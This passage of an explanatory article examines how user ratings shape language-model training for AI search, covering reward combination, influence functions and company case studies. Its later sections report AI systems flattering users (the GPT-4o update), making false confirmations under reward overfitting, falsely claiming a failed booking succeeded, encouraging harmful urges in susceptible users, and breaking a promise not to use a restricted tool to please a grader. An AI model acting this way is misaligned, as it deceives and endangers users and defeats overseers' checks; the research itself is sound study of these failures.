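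Researchers still disagree about how the changes are distributed across layers. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found most of them in the middle layers, but the 2025 study found an even spread. It also found that the updates of different models pointed in dissimilar directions. This is compatible with Zhu and colleagues' result, because two runs can change the same weight by different amounts or in opposite directions.

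### What changes inside the model

Counting changed weights doesn't show what the model has learned. Full training, plain gradient descent and a rank-1 adapter can produce similar test scores while changing the weights in very different ways, so there is no reason to expect a particular set of weights to hold the ferry correction.

Interpretability researchers therefore study the numbers that a model computes while it processes text. In activation patching, they copy some of these numbers from one run of a model into another and check whether the answer changes. If copying one layer's numbers from the trained model into the original changed the ferry answer from "yes" to "no", that layer would carry at least part of the correction. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) uses causal tests to look for the layers that matter in preference training. It notes that researchers can often trace broad behaviours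 to a small part of a model's internal representations.

According to the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), human-feedback training mainly affects how a response starts and its style, and leaves most of the mechanisms for knowledge and reasoning unchanged. This would fit the ferry case, where the first word determines most of the answer and the facts are on the page. But the survey summarises other people's work, and its conclusion may not hold for newer models trained with much more reinforcement learning. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) describes deeper effects, in which training rearranges the model's internal representations in ways that depend on the training objective. It also points out that if training changes the internal signals researchers use to interpret a model, tools built for the old version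 may give wrong results on the new one.

None of this work shows where an individual user's rating ends up. It compares models before and after training on thousands of examples.

### How much one rating matters

With a reward model, a single rating usually has a very small effect. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 comparisons between ferry answers like A and B, and users chose B in 700 of them. If the reward model fits these comparisons exactly, it scores B higher by ln(700/300), or 0.8473. One more rating that favors B increases the gap to 0.8487.

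That makes the reward gap, and therefore the average push towards "no" in the basic policy gradient, 0.17% larger. If the ferry question is one of 128 in a batch and all of them contribute equally to the gradient, the extra rating changes the batch's gradient by about 0.001%. In GRPO, the extra rating may change nothing, because when a group of answers has only two different rewards, dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages whatever the gap.

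A rating matters far more when there are few others like it. With two choices of A and two of B, the gap is 0, and one more choice of B raises it to 0.405, nearly 300 times the effect of the extra rating in the larger set. This may help explain how a single user in Hillel and colleagues' experiments could plant a false claim about an invented animal, since no other ratings would have contradicted it. Direct methods such as DPO also skip the reward model and train the language model on the rated pairs themselves. In a DPO batch of 32 pairs, each pair supplies 1/32 of the average loss.

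Researchers can estimate the effect of a single label without retraining the model. They use an influence function:

influence = −(gradient of the test loss) × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the label's loss)

The test loss measures how badly the reward model does on a set of checked examples. H describes how the gradient changes as the weights move, and including its inverse accounts for how the other training data limits how far the weights move. A positive influence means that giving the label more weight would raise the test loss. Each of the N training labels has a weight of 1/N, so removing one changes the test loss by roughly minus its influence divided by N.

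In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025), Min, Lee and colleagues applied this to a reward model trained on 15,000 comparisons. They used a test set of short, helpful answers to look for labels that had favoured length over quality. People then checked the 100 labels the method rated most harmful and found 47 wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. This makes the method useful for cleaning preference data, 20 to 40% of which is noisy according to an estimate cited in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025). But people judged 38 of the 100 labels correct, so deleting every suspect label would also discard good ones.

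The method's findings depend on the test set. Min and colleagues got good results with as few as 50 examples, but much worse results when the test examples came from a different dataset. A search team could use 50 checked pairs of answers, where one answer in each pair relies on an outdated page, and look for the ratings that most raise the reward model's score for the outdated answer relative to the other. The calculation is approximate, and its error may grow with the size of the model.

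Tracing a rating beyond the reward model is harder because, in reinforcement learning, each update affects which answers the model writes later, and those answers become new training data. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) avoids this problem by estimating the effect of each training record within a single round of PPO. *RL-IF* (2026) instead estimates how the whole run would have differed without a record. Filtering records by this estimate improved training on several tasks, including making a language model less toxic.

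Such estimates need to be checked against a simple baseline. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, trained a small model with GRPO to pick up a planted behaviour, so that the true cause was known. Ranking training steps by gradient size alone, without considering the behaviour, found the relevant steps more than four times as often as chance. On two of three training runs, this ranking did at least as well as the best method designed for the purpose. A more specific signal held up on all three runs, but only for the tokens that triggered the behaviour. A company that claims to have traced a change in its search answers to particular ratings should therefore show that its method beats ranking by gradient size.

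### Why a correction about ferries affects other answers

The ferry update changed six weights that the toy model uses for every question, so it can also change the scores for other questions. The effect on another question depends on how much its last-layer inputs overlap with the ferry question's. The overlap is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two sets of inputs. Each score for the other question changes by the step size times the ferry push times the overlap.

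| Question | Inputs | Overlap with the ferry question | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the island ferry run on Sundays in winter? | 0.5, −1.0 | 1.25 | 0.665 → 0.650 |
| Does the mountain train run on Sundays in winter? | 0.6, −0.8 | 1.10 | 0.652 → 0.639 |
| Can I make risotto without wine? | 1.0, 0.5 | 0 | 0.444 → 0.444 |
| Is my tax return due this month? | 0.4, 0.8 | −0.60 | 0.237 → 0.242 |

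If the train does run on Sundays, the ferry correction has made the right answer about the train less likely. The correction doesn't affect the risotto question, but it makes "yes" slightly more likely for the tax return question, even though nobody rated an answer about tax.

In a real model, the overlap involves every layer, and the inputs depend on the whole text so far. Ren and Sutherland's general formula multiplies the push from the training example by this overlap, then adjusts for the probabilities the model currently gives to answers to the other question. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses the formula to study models that refuse harmless requests, another case in which the effects of training can spread too far. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) applies the formula token by token and adds up the effects over an answer.

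*Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) proves that the one-step effect is symmetric. If training on a ferry answer would change the log-probability of a train answer by some amount, training on the train answer would change the log-probability of the ferry answer by the same amount. Corrections therefore interfere with each other. Including train questions whose correct answer is "yes" in the training set would help the model learn to check the timetable, because just saying "yes" less often would lower its reward on those questions.

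Companies often want a correction to affect answers to other questions too, because one that affected only answers about a single ferry would be of little use. For example, a model that learns to check dates on ferry timetables should also check them on train timetables. The same arithmetic produces the useful and the harmful effects, so engineers have to test for both.

The number of weights that change is a poor guide to how much training damages a model's other abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a better predictor in a small network that learned first to recognise clothes and then to sort handwritten digits into odd and even. The size of the weight changes explained between 34 and 58% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothes, while the KL divergence between the old and new models on the digit task explained 96%. In language models with 3 billion weights,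 the KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

Training on the model's own answers can also reduce forgetting. At the same accuracy on a new task, reinforcement learning preserved language models' earlier abilities better than supervised fine-tuning did. Imitating only the model's own correct answers worked about as well as GRPO, but a method similar to DPO that used answers from elsewhere caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. A search team can track the KL divergence on ferry questions during training as an early warning of forgetting, but it still has to test the new model on train questions to see which answers have changed.

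## Combining user ratings with accuracy and safety rewards

Most people who rate a search answer haven't checked it. A ferry user who presses thumbs-up on answer A on Friday is responding to a clear and welcome "yes", and a model trained only on such ratings would learn to give clear and welcome answers. Companies therefore also score answers in other ways. An accuracy score might be the share of an answer's claims that a fact-checking model judges correct, and a safety score might come from a classifier that recognises harmful answers. Reinforcement learning needs one reward per answer, so engineers combine the scores, and how they do this can determine whether the wrong ferry answer becomes more or less likely.

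### A sum and a gate

The simplest method is a weighted sum:

reward = w₁ × preference + w₂ × accuracy + w₃ × safety

A gate lets the preference score count only if the answer passes the other checks:

reward = preference if the answer is accurate and safe, otherwise 0

Suppose the model writes two answers to the ferry question. One is a friendly "Yes" that also gives the fare, the crossing time and the place to park. Those three details are correct but the "Yes" is wrong, so its accuracy is 0.75. A reward model trained on thumbs ratings gives it a preference score of 0.9. The other answer just says "No" and links to the current timetable. Its accuracy is 1 and its preference score is 0.4. The answers are equally safe, so the table leaves safety out.

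| Answer | Preference | Accuracy | Sum, with equal weights | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly "Yes", with three correct details | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.825 | 0 |
| Bare "No" | 0.4 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.4 |

If GRPO compares only these two answers, the sum gives the wrong one an advantage of 1 and the correct one −1, and the gate swaps these two values.

Raising the weight on accuracy above two-thirds would also put the correct answer first, but the weight needed depends on the answers. If the friendly "Yes" came with nine correct details instead of three, its accuracy would be 0.9, and the weight would have to exceed five-sixths. When the rewards are added together, a model can therefore make up for a wrong answer by surrounding it with true statements. The gate prevents this but still lets preference affect the ranking of correct answers, so a friendly "No" that suggests the Saturday boat would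 score higher than the bare "No".

Gates also have drawbacks. If every answer to a question fails the check, they all get 0 and the model learns nothing from that question, whereas a sum would still favour the least bad answer. A gate can also make the model too cautious. "Please check with the ferry company" passes because it contains no false claim. If its preference score is 0.2, it gets a higher average reward than a bare "Yes" or "No" whenever the model has less than a 50% chance of being right. Referring people elsewhere is reasonable when the only timetable is out of date, but a search product that does it often isn't very useful.

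### Why the stated weights can mislead

Adding a reward reduces the influence of the existing ones, even if their weights stay the same. Suppose GRPO compares four answers to a question about a ferry, first with only a reward of 1 for accuracy, and then with a second reward of 1 for friendliness.

| Answer | Advantage with accuracy only | Advantage with friendliness added |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and friendly | 1 | 1.41 |
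| Correct and curt | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and friendly | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong and curt | −1 | −1.41 |

The gap between a correct answer and an equally friendly wrong one has shrunk from 2 to 1.41. Training also no longer discourages the friendly wrong answer, although nobody changed the weight on accuracy.

Scores on different scales also make the weights misleading. Suppose engineers give accuracy a weight of 0.9 and preference a weight of 0.1. Accuracy is either 0 or 1, and half the answers are correct, so its standard deviation is 0.5. The preference scores come straight from a reward model and have a standard deviation of 3. Multiplying each weight by its standard deviation gives 0.45 for accuracy and 0.30 for preference, so preference has far more influence than its weight of 0.1 suggests. Once the model gets 95% of answers right, accuracy varies less and its figure drops to 0.20, which gives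 preference the larger influence.

*MO-GRPO* (2025) identifies this bias towards high-variance rewards in GRPO and corrects it by rescaling each reward according to its variance. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) similarly calculates a separate advantage for each reward within the group, adds these advantages, and rescales the totals across the batch. Ordinary GRPO adds the rewards first, which can lose information. With two answers, it gives the same advantages whether the better answer wins on one goal or on both. On competition mathematics, where the goals were correct answers and short reasoning, GDPO raised accuracy by up to 6.3% over GRPO for one small model and 2.3% for another.

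Rescaling doesn't settle which goal should come first. In the table above, the friendly wrong answer would still get 0, because its advantage for friendliness cancels its disadvantage for accuracy. Liu and colleagues also found that when one goal is much easier than another, training often favors the easy one regardless of the weights. A cheerful tone is probably easier to learn than checking the date on a timetable. Making the easy reward conditional on the harder one, as a gate does, gave better results on the priority goal than increasing that goal's weight. It also made weight adjustments work more as intended. The experiments used rewards that software could calculate, such as correctness and length, so they don't show how well the method works with noisy user ratings.

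### Separate question sets and Meta's love-reaction experiment

A company can avoid adding scores together by using different questions for each goal. Questions about ferry times could go into a set that rewards only accuracy, requests for dangerous instructions into a safety set, and questions such as "What should I do on the island?" into a preference set. The software compares answers to the same question using only one reward model, so it doesn't have to weigh safety scores against preference scores.

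However, all the sets train the same weights, so a habit learned on one can spread to the others. The preference set also has no penalty for a false claim about the island, and the company still has to decide how much each set should count.

Han and colleagues used this approach when they trained Meta's chatbot on predicted love reactions. They started from a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights and used three reward models. One scored helpfulness on instructions and reasoning questions, another scored safety on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and the third predicted love reactions on prompts from real users. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, and training moved it towards the one with the best score, with a KL penalty.

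They trained three versions, changing only the weight on hearts:

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on helpfulness | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Weight on safety | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Helpfulness as a share of all weights | 70% | 64% | 54% |
| Change in hearts from live users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
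| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts in both versions trained on hearts. The researchers had expected some conflict, because the heart model sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals. Filtering such cases out of its training data had made little difference, so they relied on the safety reward to compensate.

The moderate version received roughly 97 more hearts per million prompts and the aggressive version roughly 280 more, which are small gains in absolute terms. In percentage terms, the true gain could plausibly be 1% to 19% for the moderate version and 19% to 37% for the aggressive one. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, so search users might respond less.

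The models became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their answers stayed about the same length. They also learned to end conversations. In the heart model's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart, because people often react as they leave. The aggressive version overused farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times and the model said goodbye every time. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In search, such a model might guess which island the user meant instead of asking.

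These farewells probably account for little of the 28% gain. If messages with "bye" remained twice as likely to get a heart, the extra farewells would add only about 2%. Other cheerful closing lines may have added more, but Han and colleagues think the main change was tone. Removing the obvious farewells would therefore leave most of the effects of training on hearts in place, including any effect on helpfulness.

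The researchers considered the moderate version a good balance and found that trying several weights was an effective way to limit the damage. For future work, they suggested rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score was high. A farewell could then earn a reward at the end of a conversation but not in reply to a new question.

### Baidu: likes and clicks

An early example from search comes from the Chinese company Baidu. Jiang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *The Real, the Better*, collected about 100,000 examples of queries, AI answers and user behaviour from Baidu Search, which showed the answers above its ordinary results. They combined the behaviour into one reward:

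reward = (likes − dislikes) / (page views + clicks)

If 1,000 people saw the ferry answer, 200 clicked on it, 15 liked it and 3 disliked it, the reward would be 12/1,200, or 0.01. (This example leaves out an earlier step, in which the researchers compressed each count with a logarithm and sorted it into levels.) Dividing by views keeps answers to popular questions from getting high rewards just because more people saw them. Although the researchers describe clicks as a positive sign, more clicks lower the reward of any answer with more likes than dislikes. The formula also has no term for accuracy, so a popular wrong answer gets a high reward.

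They tested two ways of using the behaviour to train a model with 13 billion weights. The first trained a classifier to predict users' behaviour and used it as a reward model. The second described the desired behaviour in the model's instructions. A second model, called a discriminator, classified combinations of query, answer and behaviour as real or generated, and the answering model received a reward when the discriminator classified a generated combination as real.

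The second method worked better. When the researchers applied it to a model already trained on annotators' comparisons, human evaluators preferred the new version in 19% of cases and the old one in 6%, and the rest were ties. The classifier method lowered satisfaction scores. GPT-4's separate evaluation showed no significant benefit from either method. The human results suggest that behaviour can add something to annotators' judgments, but they don't establish how much of the gain was in accuracy.

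Baidu kept the same reward formula and the discriminator in its blueprint for a newer search system, *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2025). The blueprint also includes separate training in using and citing sources correctly.

### RedNote and Perplexity: gated rewards

RedNote, a Chinese social media platform, uses a gate in its AI search. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, divide their scores into two groups. The "bottom-line" group covers factual support, consistency and format. The other covers qualities such as relevance, variety and putting the answer first. The reward is:

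gate = geometric mean of (score + 0.01) / 1.01 over the bottom-line scores

reward = gate × weighted average of the other scores

All scores run from 0 to 1. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together and takes a root, so one very low score lowers it much more than it would lower an ordinary average. Adding 0.01 keeps the gate from reaching zero, which makes training more stable.

This gate is softer than the one in the ferry example. Wu and colleagues list nine bottom-line criteria. If all nine count equally and an answer scores 0 on one and 1 on the rest, the gate is 0.60. A friendly "Yes" that failed one criterion and scored 0.9 for the other qualities would get 0.54, which beats a bare "No" with 0.4. If it failed two criteria, its reward would drop to 0.32 and it would lose. Several of RedNote's criteria test for unsupported claims, so an answer with a serious error may well fail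 more than one. However, adding more bottom-line criteria to such a formula reduces the effect of each one.

The scores come from fixed rules and from AI judges that the researchers calibrated against experts' labels. User feedback instead helps choose the questions. The 500,000 training examples mix ordinary searches with searches that users had complained about. A thumbs-down on the ferry answer could therefore add the ferry question to the training examples without affecting any answer's score.

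The researchers compared the gate with a weighted sum of the same scores, using GRPO for both:

| Quality | Before reinforcement learning | Weighted sum | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding unsupported claims | 0.918 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
| Basic quality | 0.968 | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| Use of evidence | 0.581 | 0.586 | 0.709 |
| Usability | 0.794 | 0.860 | 0.910 |

The gate did better than the weighted sum on most measures, especially the use of evidence. But the weighted sum also improved on the starting model on every measure, including the bottom-line ones, so it did not make answers more appealing by making them less reliable. The researchers used the same scoring system to train and test the models, which could favour whichever model had learned its quirks. They therefore also ran a blind test in which experts compared answers to 1,000 queries, and the gated model won more often than the alternatives.

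In an A/B test on live users, the gated model increased the share of sessions in which people spent more than five seconds on the answer by 1.03%. It reduced the rate at which they immediately reworded their search by 2.81%. Serious errors stayed rare in a daily human check. The test compared the gated model with the production model before reinforcement learning, so it supports the whole training process but doesn't show that gating the rewards works better with real users than adding them. People can also spend more than five seconds on a wrong answer and believe it, so an increase in that measure doesn't show that answers became more accurate.

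One of the researchers' examples closely resembles the ferry problem. In January 2026, a user asked when they could hear a new song for free. The older model recommended a radio premiere that had taken place the previous August. The gated model's answer accounted for the premiere being over and suggested streaming services.

RedNote's AI judge agreed with experts in about 92% of cases when looking for unsupported claims, so a gate that relies on it would still pass some wrong answers and block some correct ones. The gate could also pass answer A if the old timetable were the only page available, because that page supports a "Yes". In search, the accuracy score should therefore take account of the page's date as well as whether the page supports the answer.

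Perplexity, an AI search company, described a similar principle in April 2026. In posts quoted in PulseAugur's *Perplexity details research on SFT+RL pipeline for accurate, efficient AI answers*, the company says its reward combines correctness, preference and efficiency, and counts preference only when the answer is correct. This is meant to stop the model from learning to write "better-sounding wrong answers". Perplexity first fine-tunes Alibaba's Qwen models to follow instructions and stay within safety limits, then uses on-policy reinforcement learning to improve search accuracy and reduce unnecessary tool use. It reports that the resulting models match or beat GPT models on factual accuracy at a lower cost. According to a company post reproduced by traeai, the model was already handling a significant share of Perplexity's daily traffic.

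### Using thumbs only to rank answers

A company can also leave thumbs ratings out of the reinforcement learning reward and use them only to rank candidate answers for rejection sampling, as Nie and colleagues did for Meta's AI characters. They did so because the ratings were biased and an earlier version of the model had failed after learning to exploit its reward model.

Ranking limits how far a bad habit can spread in one round. Suppose 2% of the model's replies contain an unnecessary farewell, and the thumbs score always ranks those replies first. If the model writes four candidates for each question, at least one will contain a farewell about 8% of the time. A model that perfectly imitates the selected replies would then include a farewell in about 8% of its answers. Reinforcement learning with the same score could keep raising that figure.

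But the protection weakens when a company repeats the process. Under the same assumptions, a second round would raise the share of farewells to 28% and a third to 73%. Han and colleagues also selected the best of four answers, but over about 10,000 training steps. Ranking is therefore safer mainly when the company does it in a few separate rounds and checks the results between them.

One reason to include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in the reward is that they can reveal what users want and annotators miss. Another reason is that rejection sampling makes little use of what people dislike. Meta's moderate version, which gave hearts a weight of 0.1, gained reactions without the repetitive farewells of the aggressive version. However, its helpfulness score was lower, and a search company might not accept that for a modest increase in reactions.

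The less thumbs ratings add to a company's other scores, the less it loses by leaving them out. In a small test, Nie and colleagues found that predicted thumbs-up ratings correlated highly with scores from their annotator-trained reward model. If the two usually favour the same replies, adding thumbs to the reward provides little new information, and the cases where they disagree may include many of the known biases. The researchers still consider the best use of user signals in reinforcement learning an open question, and neither Meta team tested both approaches on the same model.

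For search, the evidence favours starting by using ratings to rank answers that have passed an accuracy check. The system could generate eight ferry answers, discard any that contradict the current timetable, and use the thumbs score to choose among the rest. Users' preferences would then help decide how the model says there is no Sunday ferry, without affecting whether it says so. If an A/B test showed that this left out something users cared about, the team could try a small gated preference reward and compare the two versions on ratings and checked facts.

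## How training on ratings goes wrong

Training on ratings can make a model worse while the company's usual measures improve. This happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, flatter users so much that the company withdrew the update within days. It also happened at Meta, where the reward model gave a new model unusually high scores, but engagement then fell. Other failures have so far appeared mainly in experiments.

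### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update

People tend to rate agreement highly, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to agree with users even when the users are wrong. If the ferry user writes "I'm sure it runs on Sundays", an answer that agrees may get a thumbs-up when a correction would not.

OpenAI rolled out the GPT-4o update on April 24 and 25. ChatGPT became much more flattering, and OpenAI later described more worrying effects, such as fuelling anger, validating doubts and urging impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company knew something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, which reduced the problem without changing any weights. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

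In a short first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In a longer account on May 2, it said that the update had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including new ways to use feedback, memory (which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations) and fresher data. One change was an additional reward based on thumbs ratings.

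OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the changes may have caused the sycophancy in combination. The company believed the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account reports how heavily each reward counted or what happened when one change was removed at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs reward contributed.

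Changes that are harmless separately can cause trouble together, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the model writes two replies to the confident ferry user, one that agrees and one that corrects the mistake. The correction scores 0.3 higher on the primary reward, and the agreeable reply scores 0.5 higher on the thumbs reward. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the correction leads by 0.06 overall. Now suppose that memory makes the agreeable reply more personal, which reduces the correction's lead on the primary reward to 0.2. Without the thumbs reward, the correction would still score higher. With both memory and the thumbs reward, the agreeable reply leads by 0.01, and GRPO can magnify even a lead that small.

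In OpenAI's tests before the launch, scores on fixed sets of questions were generally fine, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and the company had not explicitly told them to look for sycophancy. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI launched the model because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

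The A/B test was a poor check on this problem because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. If users like flattery, a model trained to get thumbs-up will also do well in a test that counts thumbs-up.

OpenAI promised to treat faults in behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good, and to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also planned to give hands-on testing more influence, try an opt-in early test phase, and announce even subtle updates. In its first account, it had said it would give long-term user satisfaction much more weight when using feedback.

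Hill, Valentino-DeVries and their colleagues later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation. The company had tested several candidate versions on users, and the winner was known internally as HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate people and keep them talking. After OpenAI withdrew HH, staff concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked, which was firmer than OpenAI's early assessment.

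However, the version that OpenAI restored, a March release known as GG, was sycophantic too. OpenAI kept GG to preserve its improvements in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI said it added the thumbs reward in the April update, so that reward can't explain GG's behaviour. Ratings may still have played some part, since the first account describes them as a normal part of how OpenAI teaches its models. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, but their article doesn't attribute those cases to HH, which was available for only a few days.

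OpenAI has since trained against sycophancy. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI scored GPT-5's responses in conversations that resembled real use, and used the scores as a reward signal. On a fixed set of conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model and 0.040 for its reasoning version. In early A/B tests of the main model, sycophantic responses were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. If the same grader scored both the training and the test, some of the improvement on the fixed set could come from the model learning to be sycophantic in ways the grader misses. The A/B tests are better evidence, but OpenAI described their results as preliminary. In October 2025, OpenAI also introduced a test for emotional reliance, described in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*.

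Reducing sycophancy may also make some users like a model less. Some people found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A team that judges models by ratings and return visits could easily mistake a less sycophantic model for a worse one.

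A search team can test for sycophancy more directly by asking the ferry question once neutrally, once with "I think it runs" added, and once with "I don't think it runs" added. The answer should be the same all three times because the timetable hasn't changed.

### Overfitting the reward model

A reward model scores some answers too high, and reinforcement learning tends to steer the language model toward them. Whenever the language model happens to write one, its score is above average, so training makes similar answers more likely.

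Suppose a model gives three kinds of answer to ferry questions: 30% cite the current timetable, 69.9% are vague, and 0.1% falsely claim that the ferry company has confirmed the times. Their true values are 0.5, 0 and −1. The reward model scores the first two correctly but gives the false claim a 1, because annotators liked confident answers and almost never saw this lie. The table shows how the best policy changes as β, the weight on the KL penalty, gets smaller.

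| β | False confirmations | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 3.3% | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| 0.05 | 99% | 0.99 | −0.98 |

Moderate training improves the answers because the reward model is mostly right. Stronger training makes them worse, but the average score keeps rising, so engineers who watch only the score won't notice. Checking the reward model beforehand might not help, because a random sample of 500 answers from the original model would contain no false confirmations about 61% of the time.

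Version 12 of Meta's model for its AI characters failed in this way. Nie and colleagues measured how often their reward models preferred the new version's reply to the old version's. A reward model trained on user traffic preferred version 12's reply in 70.7% of cases, a rate that was usually 50 to 65% for successful versions. One trained on internal conversations preferred it in only 43.7%. In the A/B test, engagement depth fell by 2.9% and engagement breadth rose by just 0.05%. The previous version had raised them by 18.2% and 4.47%.

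Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model towards replies that the reward model couldn't judge reliably. They now treat a large gap between the two win rates, or an unusually high win rate, as a warning. They keep the win rate below 65% and aim for 60%. The next three versions stayed within the limit and engagement improved again, with version 14 gaining 8.8% in breadth and 11.2% in depth.

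The 65% ceiling comes from one clear failure and a handful of successes, and Meta also changed its annotation guidelines and training data after version 12, so another company would have to find its own limit. Comparing two reward models is easier to copy, but it works only if the models make different mistakes. If both were trained on ratings from annotators who never opened the timetable, both could give the false confirmation a high score.

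### Style that spreads through copying

Removing a feature from the reward model's input doesn't necessarily stop it from becoming more common in replies. In Meta's experiment, emoji use rose from 0.2 to 0.48 per reply even though emojis were removed from that input. The researchers attributed the rise to copying from earlier turns.

Training may also have reinforced the emojis because they tend to accompany something that the reward model scored highly, such as warmth. Suppose half of all replies are warm, and emojis appear in 40% of warm replies and 5% of plain ones, so 22.5% of all replies have emojis. If training makes 90% of replies warm, that share rises to 36.5%, even though emojis didn't affect any score.

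The problem can also grow from one release to the next, because a deployed model's replies become part of the conversations used to train its successor. Emoji use in Meta's models rose sharply in versions 11 and 12 before the team reduced it. Stock phrases also spread, with "OMG" appearing in about 4% of replies and "mind blown" in about 3%. In the same way, a search model could pick up a habit of adding five links by copying the answer about Sunday ferries when the user asks a follow-up question about the fare.

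Counting is enough to detect most of these habits. Nie and colleagues track features such as length, lists and emojis after each stage of training, and compare chosen answers with rejected ones to see whether a feature is becoming linked to being chosen. They also wrote software that removes repetitive phrases from training examples and the conversations used in reinforcement learning. This reduced such phrases by 60% in live traffic.

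### Manipulating susceptible users

A model that has information about its users can learn to treat them differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the possible consequences in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users and give thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. They trained the model on those ratings with KTO, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

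In one test, a user asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the model mentioned it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it instead acted as if it had never tried to book, or asked whether the trip was really a good idea.

In another test, users told the model about an urge to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most rewarded sound advice, but a few rewarded encouragement, and the background notes about those few suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage them while treating everyone else properly. It could still identify them when the notes didn't describe them as gullible.

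Arithmetic shows why training produces this result. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and encouragement scores 1 with them and −1 with everyone else, while sound advice scores the reverse. Giving everyone sound advice then averages 0.96, and encouraging everyone averages −0.96. Encouraging only the susceptible users and giving the rest sound advice averages 1. The extra 0.04 is small, but it is the only improvement left once the model gives the other 98% sound advice.

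Ordinary tests can miss this behaviour because their questions don't contain the cues that trigger it. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data. In the test about harmful urges, the added examples made the model look safer on the standard tests but didn't improve its behaviour. Williams and colleagues also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some cases, but in the booking test the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

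The experiment did not involve real people, and the researchers acknowledged that one of their four settings was unrealistic. The models had at most 27 billion weights, which is small by current standards. The experiment shows that training can teach a model to identify susceptible users if their ratings reward harmful answers, but not how many such users a real product has. A team whose product remembers its users could check for this by asking the same factual question, such as when a ferry leaves, with histories that make the user seem more or less trusting. The answers should be the same.

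### Learning to please the grader

A model could also learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and providing that. The grader might be a reward model, a test program or a monitor. This strategy is hard to detect because the model behaves the same as one that follows its developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed models' beliefs to test whether the models were trying to please the grader. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. If each copy then did what it believed the grader rewarded, the model was probably trying to please the grader.

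The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but couldn't finish its task without that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
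|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

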